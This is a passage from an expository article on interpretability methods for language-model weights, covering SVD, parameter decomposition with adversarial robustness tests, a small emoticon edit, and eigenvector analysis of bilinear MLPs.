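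In Gemma, too, the shares along 36 orthogonal directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.028. The measured average of 0.016 means that together they captured nearly 60% of the output. The shares along 36 block directions, which average 0.107, would add up to 3.9, so they must count much of the same output several times. Manvi and Tajreen also measured what the block directions captured jointly. At layer 6, the best eight for each token explained 54 percentage points more of the MLP's squared output than a random dictionary did. They give this figure only for blocks, so it is still unclear which decomposition captures more of the output with the same number of directions.

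They also report that all 182 matrices they tested, seven in each of 26 layers, passed their checks, but the checks were lenient. One check added a direction to the stream and compared the resulting change in token scores with the change predicted from the unembedding matrix. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass, and so was an overlap equivalent to two shared tokens between two lists of 20. The first six layers were exempt from this check. The software also tried several block sizes and kept the best result that passed. The original weights failed for two types of matrix, and the researchers replaced them with versions adjusted for typical activations.

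Some results were well above the thresholds. In the last layer, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.91 for the MLP and 0.75 for attention. This supports reading late write directions through the unembedding, but the same would be true of many directions, whether or not they came from blocks.

### Terms that can overlap

Like SVD, parameter decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms uvᵀ, each with one read direction and one write direction. But the directions don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more terms than the rank of the matrix. Infinitely many such sums give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which as few terms as possible matter for any single input.

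The three-feature matrix shows how this rule can recover features in superposition. One way to write the matrix is

W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ + f₃e₃ᵀ

where f is a feature's direction in the plane and e is the matching input coordinate. If only the first feature is present, the other two terms receive an input of zero, so removing either or both changes nothing. Each feature needs one term. The SVD has only two terms in total, but if they write along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second and third features each need both of them. The rule therefore favours the three overlapping terms, whose write directions are exactly the features.

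Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that earlier versions of the method identified known mechanisms in toy models, including some that worked on features in superposition. Their version for language models, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, trains a second network to estimate the importance g of each term for each token, from 0 to 1. During training, each term is multiplied by a number between g and 1, and the model's predictions must stay close to the original ones. A term with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a term with an importance of 0 may be shrunk or removed. Penalties push the importances down and discourage terms that matter for many tokens. A leftover matrix holds any difference between the sum of the terms and the original weights, and another penalty keeps it small.

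A decomposition should give the right output whichever combination of unimportant terms is removed. Suppose W is the identity and the training data contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A decomposition could give each input x its own term xxᵀ, which produces the right output for x when it acts alone. But if the second term stays on while the first input passes through, the output becomes (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). Testing many combinations exposes such terms. Random combinations may miss the worst cases, so Bushnaq and colleagues also used an adversarial search, which adjusts the multipliers step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

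### Decomposing a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, the decomposition used 9,972 of its 38,912 available terms, fewer than the 18,432 directions that SVD could return. It used 15 terms for the query matrix of layer 1. On average, 205 terms across the model mattered for any one token. Individual matrices may still have more terms than dimensions, but superposition in this small model did not require a vast number of terms overall.

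How well the terms reproduce the model depends on which ones remain:

| What remains | Loss | Share of original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All terms, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All terms, the less important ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Terms with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Terms with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

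Keeping only the terms with an importance above 0 gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training (last column), so the increases in loss are larger than they look. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 that had 16 million directions. Replacing a single layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions left a model equivalent to one with 10% of GPT-4's training. The two models are too different for a close comparison, but sparse autoencoders clearly lose a lot of performance too.

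A closer comparison was with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a much wider layer in which few units are active. When each method was trained on its usual objective, parameter decomposition needed fewer active terms to reach a given loss. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, though the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. Parameter decomposition also handled extra capacity better, using about the same number of terms when it had from half to four times the original number available. Larger transcoders used more units, partly because they split broad features into narrower ones.

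The terms were also about as easy to interpret as the units of standard transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To test this, they showed a language model several texts in which a term mattered and one in which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

In layer 1, a query term and a key term that mattered for almost every token made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query term greatly reduced this attention. This mechanism would be hard to find by applying SVD to each head separately, which would split it into pieces without showing that they belonged together.

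### Circuits that look too small

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six terms were enough to raise this to 90%. Four carried the information that a princess is female, and the other two made a pronoun likely after "lost". But the probability of "her" fell below 0.05% when the adversarial search partly restored other terms, so the six terms may not fully explain the prediction.

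A second search, whose result had to withstand such interference, kept 150 terms, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 44%. The six terms can produce the right answer, but they leave out the parts of the network that suppress competing answers. The researchers warn that any method that learns which components to keep without this kind of test may make a circuit look too small. The same objection applies to Ahmad and colleagues' masks for GPT-2's singular directions, so the 8.7% of directions they kept for the names task may be too low.

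The full decomposition also fails if an adversary searches for long enough. When the adversary could change only terms marked as unimportant, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Changing some combinations of supposedly unimportant terms can therefore wreck the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never combine in practice, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

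They also tried editing the model by changing the write direction of one term in layer 2. The term mattered at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and the edit was meant to make the model finish each one as a surprised face, with the letter "o". According to Goodfire's notes on the edit, the new write direction had to point away from "o" to make "o" more likely, because the input along the term's read direction was negative for emoticons, which a word list would not show.

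The edit worked, but LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Adapters trained on ten examples did better than the edit on nearby tokens and worse on the rest of the text. The researchers had chosen emoticons because the model had several terms devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

This method takes far more resources than SVD. The decomposition has somewhere between 60 and 150 million trained numbers, while the matrices it describes have about 28 million. Training it also requires text, the second network that estimates importance, and an adversarial search alongside the ordinary updates. The model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers say they must improve efficiency, among other things, before they can decompose larger ones.

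### Including the nonlinear function

SVD and parameter decomposition both describe the matrices around an MLP's nonlinear function, and one still has to work out what happens between them. A bilinear MLP avoids this problem. It is Llama's kind of MLP without SiLU, so it only multiplies linear functions of its input together. For any chosen output direction, the layer's output is

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

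where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and the q and λ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This describes the whole layer exactly, whereas the similar formula for the spike in Llama 2 was an approximation.

Suppose the layer computes x₁x₂. One of its input matrices picks out x₁ and the other picks out x₂, so decomposing them separately would not show that the layer multiplies the two. The matrix Q is [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], which has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. The output is therefore positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

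In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), a network for recognising handwritten digits lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when reduced to ten eigenvectors per digit. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) found that the top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

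They also tried a puzzle about a network that had learned a secret rule, which was to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with black and white swapped. An earlier solution had required the training data and a hint. The eigenvectors revealed the rule from the weights alone, since a single eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue was enough to do the task. However, the method did not work on the puzzle's original network, so they had to train a bilinear one.

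That is the main practical drawback, because most existing language models are not bilinear. Switching seems to reduce performance only slightly. In the 2025 experiments, bilinear language models performed as well as the usual kind when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. The 2024 paper also reports converting TinyLlama-1.1B, an existing language model, to a bilinear one by fine-tuning.

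Eigenvectors do not solve superposition. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so a layer can have more eigenvectors than dimensions, but those within a set are still orthogonal. If an output is the sum of the squared responses to the three features in the plane, then Q = 1.5I and the eigenvectors are as arbitrary as the singular vectors were. Squaring causes another ambiguity, because an eigenvector responds equally to an input and its negative. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to strokes with two different slants, one matching its positive part and the other its negative part.

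For language models, Pearce and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches by taking features from sparse autoencoders and using the bilinear weights to calculate how pairs of input features produce an output feature. In one small model, this revealed a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The weights show exactly how the chosen features interact, but any mistake in the features carries over into the circuit.
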